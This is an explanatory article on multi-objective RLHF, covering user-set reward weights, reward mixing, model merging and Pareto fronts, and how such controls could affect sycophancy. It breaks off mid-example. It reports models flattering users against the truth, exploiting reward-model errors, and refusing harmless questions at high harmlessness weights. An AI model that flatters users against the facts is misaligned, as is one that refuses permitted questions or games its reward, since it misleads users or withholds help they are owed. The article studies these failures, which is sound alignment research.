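# User-chosen objective weights: reward mixing, parameter merging and the risk of sycophancy

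## What the weights are and where a user can set them

Training gives an AI assistant a settled manner, such as how long its answers run, how readily it contradicts people and how much it cushions bad news. Usually the developer chooses this manner once for all users. Some machine-learning researchers instead train on several objectives separately, for instance helpfulness, bluntness and agreeableness, and let each user decide how much each one counts. The numbers that record this decision are the user's objective weights. This approach could produce assistants that suit the people who use them, but it also raises a worry about sycophancy, roughly the tendency of language models to tell users what they would like to hear.

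Suppose a man asks an assistant what it thinks of his plan to leave his job and sell monthly boxes of houseplants. He will charge £20 a box, but by his own estimate the plants, packing and postage will cost £23. A blunt reply tells him that he will lose £3 on every box and should keep his job. A softened reply tells him that the plants are well chosen and the idea is appealing, but that he will lose £3 on every box and should keep his job until he has fixed the price. A flattering reply tells him that the idea is wonderful and that he has a real eye for business.

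The blunt and softened replies differ only in tone, and both tell him about the £3. The softened and flattering replies sound much alike for a sentence or so, but then lead him to opposite conclusions. A user who asks for "more agreeable" answers could mean either the softened reply or the flattering one.

### How one reward comes to stand for everyone

A language model is a *policy* that assigns a probability, π(y|x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. To shape the policy, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. They use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They usually fit it so that the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first response to the second. Developers then train the policy with reinforcement learning from human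 feedback (RLHF). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable.

The score is only a stand-in for what people want, a "proxy reward" in the vocabulary of Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. A policy under enough pressure can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. Training maximises

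E[r(x,y)] − β · E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)],

where r is the reward, π₀ is the frozen starting model, both averages run over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of drift. A high β keeps the policy close to home, and a low one lets the reward dominate.

Models can still learn to write long, repetitive answers despite the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, trained seven-billion-parameter models with β at 0.1, using a method that learns directly from the comparisons but keeps the same kind of penalty. Almost all the trained models wrote far longer and more repetitive answers than the starting model, up to about 970 words on one dataset. Blocking repetition during generation roughly halved the length.

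Now suppose that 60 of every 100 annotators prefer the softened reply about the houseplants and 40 prefer the blunt one. Nobody here has made a mistake; they want different things. But the reward model has one score for each reply, so all it can record is a gap of log(60/40), about 0.41, in favour of softness. If the starting model gives the two replies equal odds and β is 1, the best policy produces the softened reply 60% of the time. If β is 0.1, the gap counts ten times over. The odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the softened reply comes out roughly 98 times in 100. (The example ignores every other possible reply.)

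*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the learning target of current practice as an average, the expected value of individual users' preferences across the population. Optimisation can turn that average into something closer to a majority verdict, and a user who wanted a blunt answer mostly gets a softened one. Rame and colleagues also object on grounds of responsibility, because engineers who fix the trade-offs before training choose them for everyone.

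### Objective weights, merging coefficients and the Pareto front

The alternative is to keep the objectives apart, with a separate reward model for each, such as one for bluntness and another for agreeableness. A user's *objective weights*, written μ, are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each reward counts. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), a paper on aligning models to several objectives, follows this convention, as does most of the field. Guan and colleagues let a user's stance on each quality range from −1 to 1, so a user can count a quality against a reply. With non-negative weights, someone who dislikes agreeableness can only set its weight to zero, unless the developer has also trained an opposite objective.

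The table shows four example policies, with each policy's average score out of 10 on both objectives. The last three columns give each policy's total for three users, calculated by multiplying each score by the user's weight for that objective and adding the results. In each pair of weights, the weight on bluntness comes first.

| Policy | Bluntness | Agreeableness | μ = (0.8, 0.2) | μ = (0.5, 0.5) | μ = (0.2, 0.8) |
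|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Policy D is never the best choice, because B beats it on both objectives. A, B and C make up the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that nobody can improve on one objective without a loss on another. The weights pick a policy on the front, but changing the weights doesn't always change the policy. B stays the best choice for any bluntness weight between about 0.43 and 0.67, so a user who moves from 0.45 to 0.65 still gets B, while a further move to 0.70 switches to A. The front also depends on how the policies were trained. As Rame and colleagues point out, better data or a better algorithm could push the whole front outwards, and in real applications nobody knows where the true front lies.

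Some objectives hardly need to be traded off against each other. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in 2.7% of response pairs, while helpfulness and concision did so in 77.4%. Training improved helpfulness and correctness together at every weight they tried, but under their main training setup, no weight improved both helpfulness and concision.

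Counting conflicts predicted the results poorly on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Conflict rates there were only 16% to 19%, yet none of the trained models improved both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez attribute much of this failure to length and repetition distorting the scores. They also trained each model only once. None of their seven pairs of objectives includes agreeableness, so their study doesn't test whether agreeableness and accuracy conflict.

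*Merging coefficients*, written λ, are also non-negative and also sum to 1, which makes them easy to confuse with μ. They multiply parameters, the numbers inside the network. If θ₁ is a model trained for bluntness and θ₂ a model trained for agreeableness from the same starting point, a merged model has the parameters λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂, and Rame and colleagues call such a blend a rewarded soup. (Machine-learning papers often call parameters "weights" as well, which does not help.)

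A network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters, so a model halfway between two others need not behave halfway between them. Rame and colleagues allow either setting the parameter weights λ equal to the reward weights μ or searching for a better λ on validation examples. *Merge and Guide* (2025), which combines merged models with guided generation, describes λ = μ as normal practice for merging such specialised models and argues that the result is not optimal. A setting of "70% blunt" could therefore mean 70% of the reward or 70% of the parameters, and the user may notice a difference between the two.

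### Where the user's weights come in

Before training, the developer can mix the reward scores in the user's proportions and train a policy for that mix. After training, the developer can blend the parameters of finished models in proportions derived from the user's weights. The user's weights can also be applied at inference, when the model answers, through an instruction in the prompt or through a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank update to a frozen model's weight matrices that takes little storage and is easy to swap.

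These categories overlap slightly, because an adapter is itself a product of training, and Tsoi and Dönmez merge adapters. *MAVIS* (2025), a paper on steering a model during generation, draws its main distinction between methods that have to alter the language model, including parameter merging, and steering that leaves the model unchanged.

The most important difference for the user is when the weights are set. A mix fixed before training serves people who want that mix. Blending and inference-time control let someone try a setting, read the answers and change it. Rame and colleagues argue that choosing the weights after training leads to better-informed trade-offs, more transparency and more fairness. That seems right for the length of a summary, but it is less obvious for agreeableness, because the user has to judge a setting by answers that may already be flattering them.

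### What counts as sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used "sycophancy" for responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, and found it in all five assistants tested. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader definition that suits advice better. It defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

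The definition depends on the word "inappropriate". A reply that agrees with the man that his houseplant box plan is promising may be right if the boxes cost £13 to make and post, but it is sycophantic if they cost £23. For this reason, Bhattacharjee and colleagues label how well supported each user's claim is before they grade the response to it. Their method does not cover questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference answer, and many questions about business plans are of that kind.

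Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, call a response sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the response shifts towards the cue; and the shift reduces truthfulness, scrutiny or needed correction. The flattering reply meets all three. The softened reply fails the third because it acknowledges the man's hope but still delivers the correction. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement are not sycophantic by themselves.

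Raising the weight on bluntness is no sure way to lower sycophancy either, because a blunt answer can still be sycophantic. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) treats manner and judgement as separate axes, using the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise rate as poor. If the model replies with a curt "I like the poem", it makes no effort to engage, but it has still changed its judgement to suit the user. In the houseplant example, the equivalent would be "Fine. Quit your job." Bhattacharjee and colleagues also include agreement with distorted beliefs that run a person down, so if the man writes that he is hopeless at everything and the assistant flatly confirms it, that is inappropriate agreement too.

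Isley and colleagues have evidence that a reply's tone can change without changing its verdict. They took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite them to be more receptive, meaning more visibly willing to engage with the other person's view. The rewrites kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, but scored higher on common measures of "social" sycophancy, which count features such as validation and indirectness. In a separate experiment with 200 participants, people rated receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, even though the rewrites still told the asker that he or she was wrong. The gain was only 0.13 for rewrites of model-written replies. People can evidently want an answer that is both gentler and honest. But when the researchers instructed two models to be more receptive, the models'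 verdicts also moved towards the user, so a setting meant to change only tone may also change the verdict.

Researchers do not agree on where softness becomes sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 to +3. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone or avoidance of critique averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The disagreement extends to benchmarks. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures validation and framing.

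Ordinary raters also do not fully separate empathy from sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a questionnaire to measure sycophancy, people's ratings of the two tended to rise together. Experimenters can hold tone constant while varying sycophancy, but a user who moves a slider cannot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, the AI conditions shared the same style instructions and differed only in how they treated the participant's views.

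In ordinary RLHF, the developer is answerable for any pull towards agreement that training creates. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% blame preference learning for sycophancy, but the data only partly support that view. Across three preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable response was preferred more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often widest where agreement was warranted anyway. The pooled reward therefore creates some pull towards agreement, but less than the usual account implies.

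Objective weights would let a user strengthen or weaken that pull, perhaps without knowing it, since "agreeable" can mean kind or compliant. User control might therefore shift some of the risk of sycophancy from the developer's training choices to the user's settings. Some of the risk may stay with the developer, who would still decide which responses earn the agreeableness reward.

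## Mixing rewards with a weighted sum

The most direct way to apply a user's objective weights is to build them into the reward. The developer has a reward model for each objective, and adds up their scores for a response y to a prompt x in the user's proportions:

R(x,y) = μ₁r₁(x,y) + μ₂r₂(x,y) + … + μₙrₙ(x,y) = Σᵢ μᵢrᵢ(x,y).

Here n is the number of objectives, rᵢ is the score on objective i, and μᵢ is the user's weight on it. Since R is a single number, the developer can train on it exactly as in ordinary RLHF, with the same penalty, scaled by β, for drifting from the frozen starting model π_ref. This is called a KL penalty because it measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

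If the policy could take any form at all, the best one for this user would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σᵢ μᵢrᵢ(x,y) / β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's weighted score. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. No policy beats π* because the training objective equals β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The policy cannot affect the first term, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. Real networks fall short of π*. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) attributes the shortfall to imperfect training, the limits of what a network can represent and, in some cases, the sharing of one model among many users.

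### Three replies and one moving weight

In the example of the man with the houseplant boxes, we now call the blunt reply "candid" to distinguish it from the bluntness objective. The reward model scores below are invented.

| Reply | Helpful | Blunt | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Softened | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Flattering | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

He keeps the weight on bluntness at 0.2 and splits the remaining 0.8 between the other two objectives. With weight a on agreeableness and 0.8 − a on helpfulness, the totals are 0.88 − 0.7a for the candid reply, 0.64 − 0.1a for the softened one and 0.26 + 0.7a for the flattering one.

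The candid reply has the highest total until a reaches 0.40. The softened reply then leads until a = 0.475, after which the flattering reply wins. He can therefore raise the weight from 0 to almost 0.40 without changing the best reply, which then changes twice within 0.075. Most people who ask for a kinder assistant probably want the softened reply, but it wins only in that narrow range, and by no more than 0.026. The flattering reply can win with a helpfulness score of 0.3 because a sum lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another, unless the developer also sets a minimum standard for helpfulness.

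The KL penalty replaces these jumps with gradual changes. The table shows the case where β is 0.1 and the starting model can give only these three replies, each with equal probability.

| Agreeableness weight a | Totals (candid, softened, flattering) | Candid | Softened | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.670, 0.610, 0.470 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.40 | 0.600, 0.600, 0.540 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
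| 0.44 | 0.572, 0.596, 0.568 | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| 0.475 | 0.548, 0.593, 0.593 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 0.60 | 0.460, 0.580, 0.680 | 7% | 25% | 68% |

With this much smoothing, the model gives the flattering reply 22% of the time at a = 0.40, well before it becomes the best reply. A lower β restores the jumps. At β = 0.01, the model gives the softened reply 87% of the time when a = 0.44 but only 12% of the time when a = 0.50, where the flattering reply makes up nearly all the rest.

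The weight at which flattery becomes the more likely reply also depends on the starting model. If that model is already twice as likely to flatter the man as to give him the softened reply, then at β = 0.1 the two replies become equally likely at a weight of about 0.39 instead of 0.475. Two assistants with the same control and reward models could therefore differ in how far a user can turn the control before flattery becomes more likely than the softened reply.

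### What the sum gets wrong

The example put every score between 0 and 1, but reward models from different sources rarely share a scale. Adding a constant to one model's scores has no effect because Z(x) cancels it, but multiplying them moves the switching points. If the agreeableness model returned 0.4, 1.2 and 2.0 instead of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the switching points would fall to 0.24 and about 0.32. A user who kept their weight at 0.35 would then get the flattering reply instead of the candid one.

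Developers therefore normalise the rewards. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each score r with (r − mean)/(2 × standard deviation) + 1, and updates the mean and standard deviation during training. An average response then scores 1 on every objective, and a response one standard deviation better scores 1.5. This puts the objectives on a common scale, but the meaning of a weight then depends on the responses the model is currently writing. If these are all about equally agreeable, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. Developers can instead rescale each reward to run from roughly 0 to 1, but they have to know its range beforehand.

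Rewards can also overlap. Suppose the people who judged helpfulness slightly favored agreement, so that the helpfulness score includes a fifth of the agreeableness score. A user who sets agreeableness to 0 and helpfulness to 0.8 still gives agreement an effective weight of 0.16. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a slight preference for agreeable responses in preference data, which makes this overlap plausible, but none of the work discussed here has measured it in a system with user-set weights.

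Other pairs of rewards conflict, and some have little to do with each other. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way, using responses from a model not yet trained on either reward. Chance would give 50%. Helpfulness and harmlessness agreed on only 26% of pairs, and helpfulness and humour on 36% to 38%, so more of one usually means less of the other. For summaries, quality and faithfulness to the source agreed on about 44%. When the researchers used a different reward model for summary quality, their method produced nearly identical responses at every weighting. Separate training runs for each weighting produced only slightly more varied results. A user who adjusted the weights could see little change and conclude that the control was broken.

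A more serious problem is that extreme weights expose a reward model's faults. In the formula for π*, the score on objective i is multiplied by μᵢ/β, so raising a weight from 0.1 to 0.8 has the same effect on that reward as cutting the KL penalty to an eighth. The policy then has eight times the incentive to exploit the reward model's errors. Lee and colleagues found that, at high harmlessness weights, models trained on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, while a separate harmlessness model not used in training gave them lower scores. The fault did not appear on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts that a model should usually refuse.

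The same could happen with agreeableness. A reward model trained mostly on polite, well-founded agreement may also give high scores to praise for a business that loses £3 a box, and a user who turns the weight up would discover this before the developer did. Developers can make this mistake themselves. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o whose changes included a new reward signal. A control's label may also be misleading. The "humour" reward in Lee and colleagues' experiments comes from a classifier that in practice favours short, casual replies over long explanations.

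Even with perfect reward models, maximizing a weighted sum can't reach every sensible trade-off. Suppose the softened reply's helpfulness were 0.6 instead of 0.7, with its other scores unchanged. It would still be on the Pareto front, since the candid reply is less agreeable and the flattering one less helpful. But its total would be 0.56 at every a, and one of the other two would always score higher. Adjusting all three weights doesn't help either. The average of the candid and flattering scores is (0.6, 0.45, 0.6), which is at least as good as the softened reply's (0.6, 0.4, 0.6) on every objective, so at least one of those two replies always scores at least as high as the softened one.

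The front is not concave, because the softened reply sits in a dent. In theory a policy can fill the dent by choosing at random between the extremes, and Lee and colleagues note that weighted sums reach the whole front if policies can mix freely in this way. Random choice has a good average score, but it gives the man with the houseplants either a harsh truth or a pleasant falsehood, and he might prefer one reply that is both kind and true. The KL penalty helps a little. At β = 0.1 the softened reply would still appear about 31% of the time near the point where the extremes tie, though it would never be the most likely reply unless the starting model already favoured it.

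Weighted sums also work poorly when the front is straight. He and colleagues trained a simulated fisherman who could either fish or gather wood, with equal chances of success at each. Time spent on one activity is taken from the other, so the front is a straight line, and the best policy for any weighting other than 50:50 is to do only one of the two. When the researchers trained on weighted sums from 0.1 to 0.9, one reward mostly dominated, although someone who sets wood at 0.6 presumably wants some fish.

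### From one model per weighting to one model for all

The formula for π* describes the best policy for one set of weights, so a user with different weights needs a different policy. In the standard procedure, as Rame and colleagues describe it, the developer picks a set of weightings, trains a separate model for each, keeps them all, and later selects the one that scores best on the user's own preferences. The weightings must be closely spaced because a small change in preferences can change the best policy a great deal.

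The number of models to train grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to weight two objectives, 66 ways to weight three and 1,001 ways to weight five. Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor to train a seven-billion-parameter model for 11 weightings. At the same rate, 66 weightings would take more than 600 hours, and engineers would then have to store and serve 66 versions. Steps of 0.1 are still too coarse for the houseplant example. With the bluntness weight kept at 0.2, the candid and softened replies tie for the highest score at a = 0.4, and the flattering reply scores highest at a = 0.5, so no model with that bluntness weight has the softened reply as its only best answer.

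A single model can instead take the weights as an input. At each training step, the developer draws a set of weights, writes it into the prompt, has the model respond, and scores the response with those weights. The model learns to adjust its responses to the weights, so the user can change them without further training. Prompted-MORL, a 2023 baseline, had already included preferences in the prompt.

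Two methods from 2024 established the idea in different forms. One, Rewards-in-Context, as He and colleagues describe it, puts reward scores into the prompt instead of weights. The developer scores existing responses, writes the scores next to the prompts, and trains the model to reproduce each response given its scores. When a user sets the weights, a separate function translates them into target scores. The method is simple and avoids reinforcement learning, but the developer must know the range of each reward, and imitation alone does little to push the model beyond the scores it has seen. The model may also learn the quirks of the reward models used in training. When Lee and colleagues re-scored the responses with reward models not used in training, Rewards-in-Context did much worse than the methods that used reinforcement learning.

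Conditional Language Policy builds the user's weights into the network. According to Lee and colleagues, it keeps several copies of some parameters and combines them in proportions that depend on those weights. The Conditional Language Policy paper also found that models which receive the weights only through the prompt are sensitive to which weightings they are trained on. For example, a model trained mostly on balanced weights may handle extreme ones badly.

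### Three methods from 2026

Lee and colleagues start from that sensitivity. They write the weights in plain English at the head of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. They draw the training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that sum to 1 and can favour balanced weights, extreme ones or neither. No fixed choice worked everywhere. Of three fixed options, favouring balanced weights was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness.

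Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the distribution of weightings during training. After each small batch of responses, a second algorithm, the adversary, shifts the distribution towards the weightings on which the policy scores worst, and the policy then trains on weightings drawn from the new distribution. The adversary uses roughly each score's rank within the batch, which keeps the reward with the largest numbers from dominating the adversary's choice. The policy still trains on the raw weighted sum, so the scale problem remains in its own training.

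Researchers often compare methods by *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that a set of policies matches or beats, measured from a fixed poor starting point. A larger hypervolume is better, but figures from different papers aren't comparable because their starting points and scales differ. Over five training runs on BeaverTails, MAESTRO averaged 10.59 for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 9.48 for the strongest competitor, a method that merges separately trained models. For humour and helpfulness, the figures were 8.87 and 6.98. On summaries the two were almost level, at 1.48 and 1.47. At the worst-served weighting of harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's weighted score was 0.76, against 0.41 for the best competitor. Training took 8.95 GPU hours.

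One sample prompt is a question about which animals a person can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about licences and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. The equal-weight answer is the encouraging one because it adds the legal advice without leaving out anything the user asked for.

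Lee and colleagues also took a model trained on one pair of objectives and gave it prompts that named the other pair. Its responses covered most of the range of a model trained for that pair, and four to five times the range that the starting model covered with the same prompts. They conclude that the model has learned to act on stated preferences in general. If so, someone could type "80% agreeable" into a system that has no agreeableness reward and get a response to it. Whether "agreeable" meant kind or compliant would then depend on the model's associations with the word rather than on a developer's choice. This is a guess based on a transfer between humour and harmlessness, and the paper did not test agreeableness.

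He and colleagues worry more about whether a model follows the weights it is given at all. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), also puts the weights in the prompt but adds a second goal to the weighted sum. It penalises the model when the mean squared gap between its average normalised rewards and the weights exceeds 0.1. At each step, an algorithm decides how much the weighted sum and the penalty should count so that, where possible, neither improves at the other's expense. An approximation keeps the amount of computation close to that of ordinary RLHF, and they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card.

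In a plain weighted sum, a low weight on helpfulness means that helpfulness matters little when it conflicts with another objective. In MOC, the penalty also makes the weight a target for the helpfulness score. Because an average response has a normalised score of 1, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a score one standard deviation below average, and a weight of 0 to two standard deviations below. The weighted sum still pushes scores up and the penalty allows some distance from the target, so scores need not fall that low. But where the penalty applies, it can hold helpfulness down even when a more helpful response would do no worse on the other objectives. This seems harmless for an objective like humour, but it would be strange to build a system that treats accuracy this way.

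The extra goal makes the model follow its weights more closely. He and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the scores rise in exactly the same order as the weights and about 0 when there is no relation. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the full method reached 0.96. Without the penalty, tau fell to 0.56 and hypervolume fell from 10.9 to 6.3. With the penalty alone, the model barely responded to the weights. In the main two-objective tests, on Llama 2, MOC reached 1.00, but so did separate training for each weighting, and merged models reached 0.96 and 1.00, so matching the order is easy with two objectives. With three, MOC's average fell to 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

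Its hypervolume was 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, where no competitor passed 6.8, but for harmlessness and helpfulness the lead was only 10.2 to 9.3. These scores come from reward models, not human raters, and the sample answers are a reason for some caution. Asked how to get close to a crocodile safely, the model with all its weight on humour recommends a really big hat. At equal weights it suggests enchantments and leather armour. He and colleagues present this second answer as a successful blend of humour and usefulness, but it reads like advice for a video game and seems unlikely to help anyone near a real crocodile.

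Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, address a different problem, which is that training can stall when objectives conflict. Their Pareto-Lenient Consensus changes how the training algorithm adds up the effects of each token, roughly a word or part of a word. For every objective, the algorithm estimates whether a token did better or worse than expected. If it did worse on one objective but the others gained overall, the method shrinks that loss, almost to zero when the gain is large. The aim is to accept a temporary setback on one objective to reach a better trade-off later.

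This leniency can reverse the effect of training on a token. For example, if helpfulness and agreeableness have equal weights, and a token does 0.2 better than expected on agreeableness but 0.6 worse on helpfulness, the ordinary sum is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.2, so training makes the token less likely. Under the lenient rule, with its temperature (the setting that controls how sharply it discounts losses) at 0.05, only about 4% of the helpfulness loss counts. The sum becomes roughly +0.09, and training makes the token more likely. The rule discounts losses in agreeableness just as much, so it has no built-in bias towards flattery. With only two objectives, though, the "consensus" that excuses a loss is just the other objective. Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency fades as training settles, under assumptions that include shrinking noise in the estimates, but they acknowledge that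 it might last much longer in practice.

On HH-RLHF, with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 7.49 when judged by another language model. The best competing multi-objective method scored 7.03 and Rewards-in-Context 6.49. But a model trained on just one of the two rewards scored 7.13, so the added complexity brought only a modest gain. The balance between objectives also depends on the temperature, a setting that users never see. In a test with humour and helpfulness, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the humour score from 0.97 to 1.69 and cut the helpfulness score from 1.71 to 0.83, reversing which objective scored higher. The method also takes the weights during training rather than in the prompt, so a user who wants a new weighting needs a new training run.

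None of these three papers trains an agreeableness objective or reports a measure of sycophancy in its main experiments. All three test helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and the papers on MAESTRO and MOC add the quality and faithfulness of summaries. Faithfulness comes closest to accuracy, but it only checks that a summary adds nothing to its source, which is weak evidence of whether a model will contradict a hopeful user. The measures of success don't detect sycophancy either. A model could get a perfect Kendall's tau if it praised the houseplant boxes more warmly, and mentioned the £3 less often, with every increase in the agreeableness weight.

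## Merging models trained on separate rewards

Training a separate model for every weighting is expensive, and a single model that reads the weights from its prompt may not follow them closely. In principle, parameter merging avoids both problems. The developer trains one model per objective and, once a user has chosen weights, uses them to average the models' parameters. Three objectives need three training runs, whereas reward mixing needs 66 to cover every weighting in steps of 0.1. But each model trains on only one reward, so none is rewarded for compromising between objectives.

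### The recipe for a rewarded soup

Rame and colleagues start from one model that has already learned to follow instructions. They copy it once for each reward and train each copy with reinforcement learning on that reward alone, giving specialised models with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The merged model has parameters λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … and takes no more compute to run than any one of the specialised models. A developer who knows the user's objective weights μ can use them directly as the merging coefficients λ. Otherwise the developer tries many values of λ, has each merged model answer a set of validation prompts, and keeps the one whose answers score best on the user's own reward. This search requires no further training, but it does require a way to score answers as the user would. Personalized Soups, also from 2023, merges models in the same way after training each one on a single preference.

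Suppose the man with the houseplant boxes writes to a starting model that is equally likely to give each of the three replies, with β at 0.1 and the same helpfulness and agreeableness scores as before. A model trained only on helpfulness would give the candid reply 88% of the time and the softened one 12%. A model trained only on agreeableness would flatter him 98% of the time. Choosing between these two models by coin toss would produce the softened reply only 7% of the time. A model trained on an equal mix of the two rewards would produce it 42% of the time and flatter him equally often. Merging therefore has to produce something like this third model from two that rarely give the softened reply.

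Merging reproduces the mixed policy exactly in one special case. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible continuation, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that if two models differ only in a linear final layer, averaging their parameters averages their logits. If the three replies were the only possible continuations, each model's logits would be its rewards divided by β, plus a constant, so averaging the two models' logits would give the mixed policy with its 42%. Setting λ equal to μ would then be correct.

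Fine-tuning usually changes many layers, and the network multiplies their effects together and passes them through non-linear functions. Rame and colleagues therefore rely on the specialised models having similar parameters. When the differences are small, the network's output is nearly linear in its parameters, so the merged model's output is roughly an average of the specialised models' outputs. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance between the models' parameters.

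The models must all start from the same parameters, because two networks can behave identically even when their parameters are far apart. Inside an attention layer, for example, a language model compares tokens by multiplying a "query" matrix with a "key" matrix. Flipping the sign of both matrices leaves their product, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. Shi and colleagues took two small models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality, and flipped these signs in the last two layers of one of them. Merging had worked well before the flip, but afterwards the merged models did noticeably worse.

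### Two hypotheses and a lemma

Rame and colleagues rest the method on two working hypotheses, which they test by experiment and prove only in simplified settings. The first is *linear mode connectivity*, a term from earlier work on ordinary supervised training. For several rewards they define it as

Rₖ(Σᵢ λᵢθᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢRₖ(θᵢ) for every reward k and every choice of λ.

The left side is the merged model's score on reward k, and the right side is the average of the specialised models' scores on that reward, weighted by λ. This average is also the expected score from picking one specialised model at random with probabilities λ. An equal-weight merge of the helpful and agreeable models must therefore be at least as helpful and at least as agreeable, on average, as a model picked from the two by coin toss.

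The second hypothesis, *Pareto optimality*, requires much more than the first. It holds if the merged models cover the whole Pareto front, meaning that for every best trade-off achievable with the same training procedure, some λ gives a model with the same scores.

The second hypothesis implies a lemma that if a user's own reward is a weighted sum of the trained rewards, some merged model is as good for that user as any model could be. Let θ be the best possible model for the user. It lies on the Pareto front, because a model that improved on θ for one reward without losing on another would have a higher weighted sum. This step needs a little more care when a weight is zero. By the hypothesis, some merged model has the same scores as θ, so it is just as good for the user.

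The lemma has two limits that matter for a control on agreeableness. It proves that a suitable λ exists, but not that λ equals μ. It also covers only weighted sums, which excludes the reward of a user who wants kindness to count only after a reply meets a minimum standard of accuracy. However, Rame and colleagues found that merging often helped on non-linear measures too.

### The experiments of 2023

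The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, a small model by later standards, which had been fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset to follow instructions. Rame and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on it with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The five tasks were summarizing news, summarizing Reddit posts, answering Stack Exchange questions, writing film reviews and general assistance. During training, the outputs were 16 to 32 tokens long, about the length of a sentence.

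For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other factuality. Rame and colleagues compared the merged models with models trained on various weighted sums of the two rewards. They measured hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike in the reward-mixing papers above. The merged models did slightly worse than the trained ones on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit (1.176 against 1.186). Merging therefore came close to the results of reward mixing with two training runs instead of many.

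For the other tasks, Rame and colleagues trained only one comparison model, on an equal mix of the two rewards, and the front of merged models passed through that model's scores. They also averaged four assistant models, each trained on a different reward model, and the merged model traded off all four rewards. In image captioning, where they could check more weightings, setting λ equal to μ was close to the best choice. The method still worked when they doubled the length of training for news summaries and captions.

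These results were encouraging for 2023, but most of the language tasks combined rewards that conflicted little. Outside summarisation, every reward model scored whether an answer was adequate, and the models differed mainly in their architecture and training. Rame and colleagues report that merging does better, relative to reward mixing, when the rewards are similar. In their image experiments, results got worse when they added a reward that ran against image quality, and they expect less favourable results for fully antagonistic rewards. Opposed rewards push the models further apart, and the hypotheses depend on the models staying close. Rewards for bluntness and agreeableness are probably more opposed than two scores of whether an answer is adequate.

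### Why half and half may not be half and half

Even when merging can reach the right model, the user's weights may select the wrong one. Imagine a network with a single parameter θ and two rewards:

R₁ = −θ² and R₂ = −4(θ − 1)².

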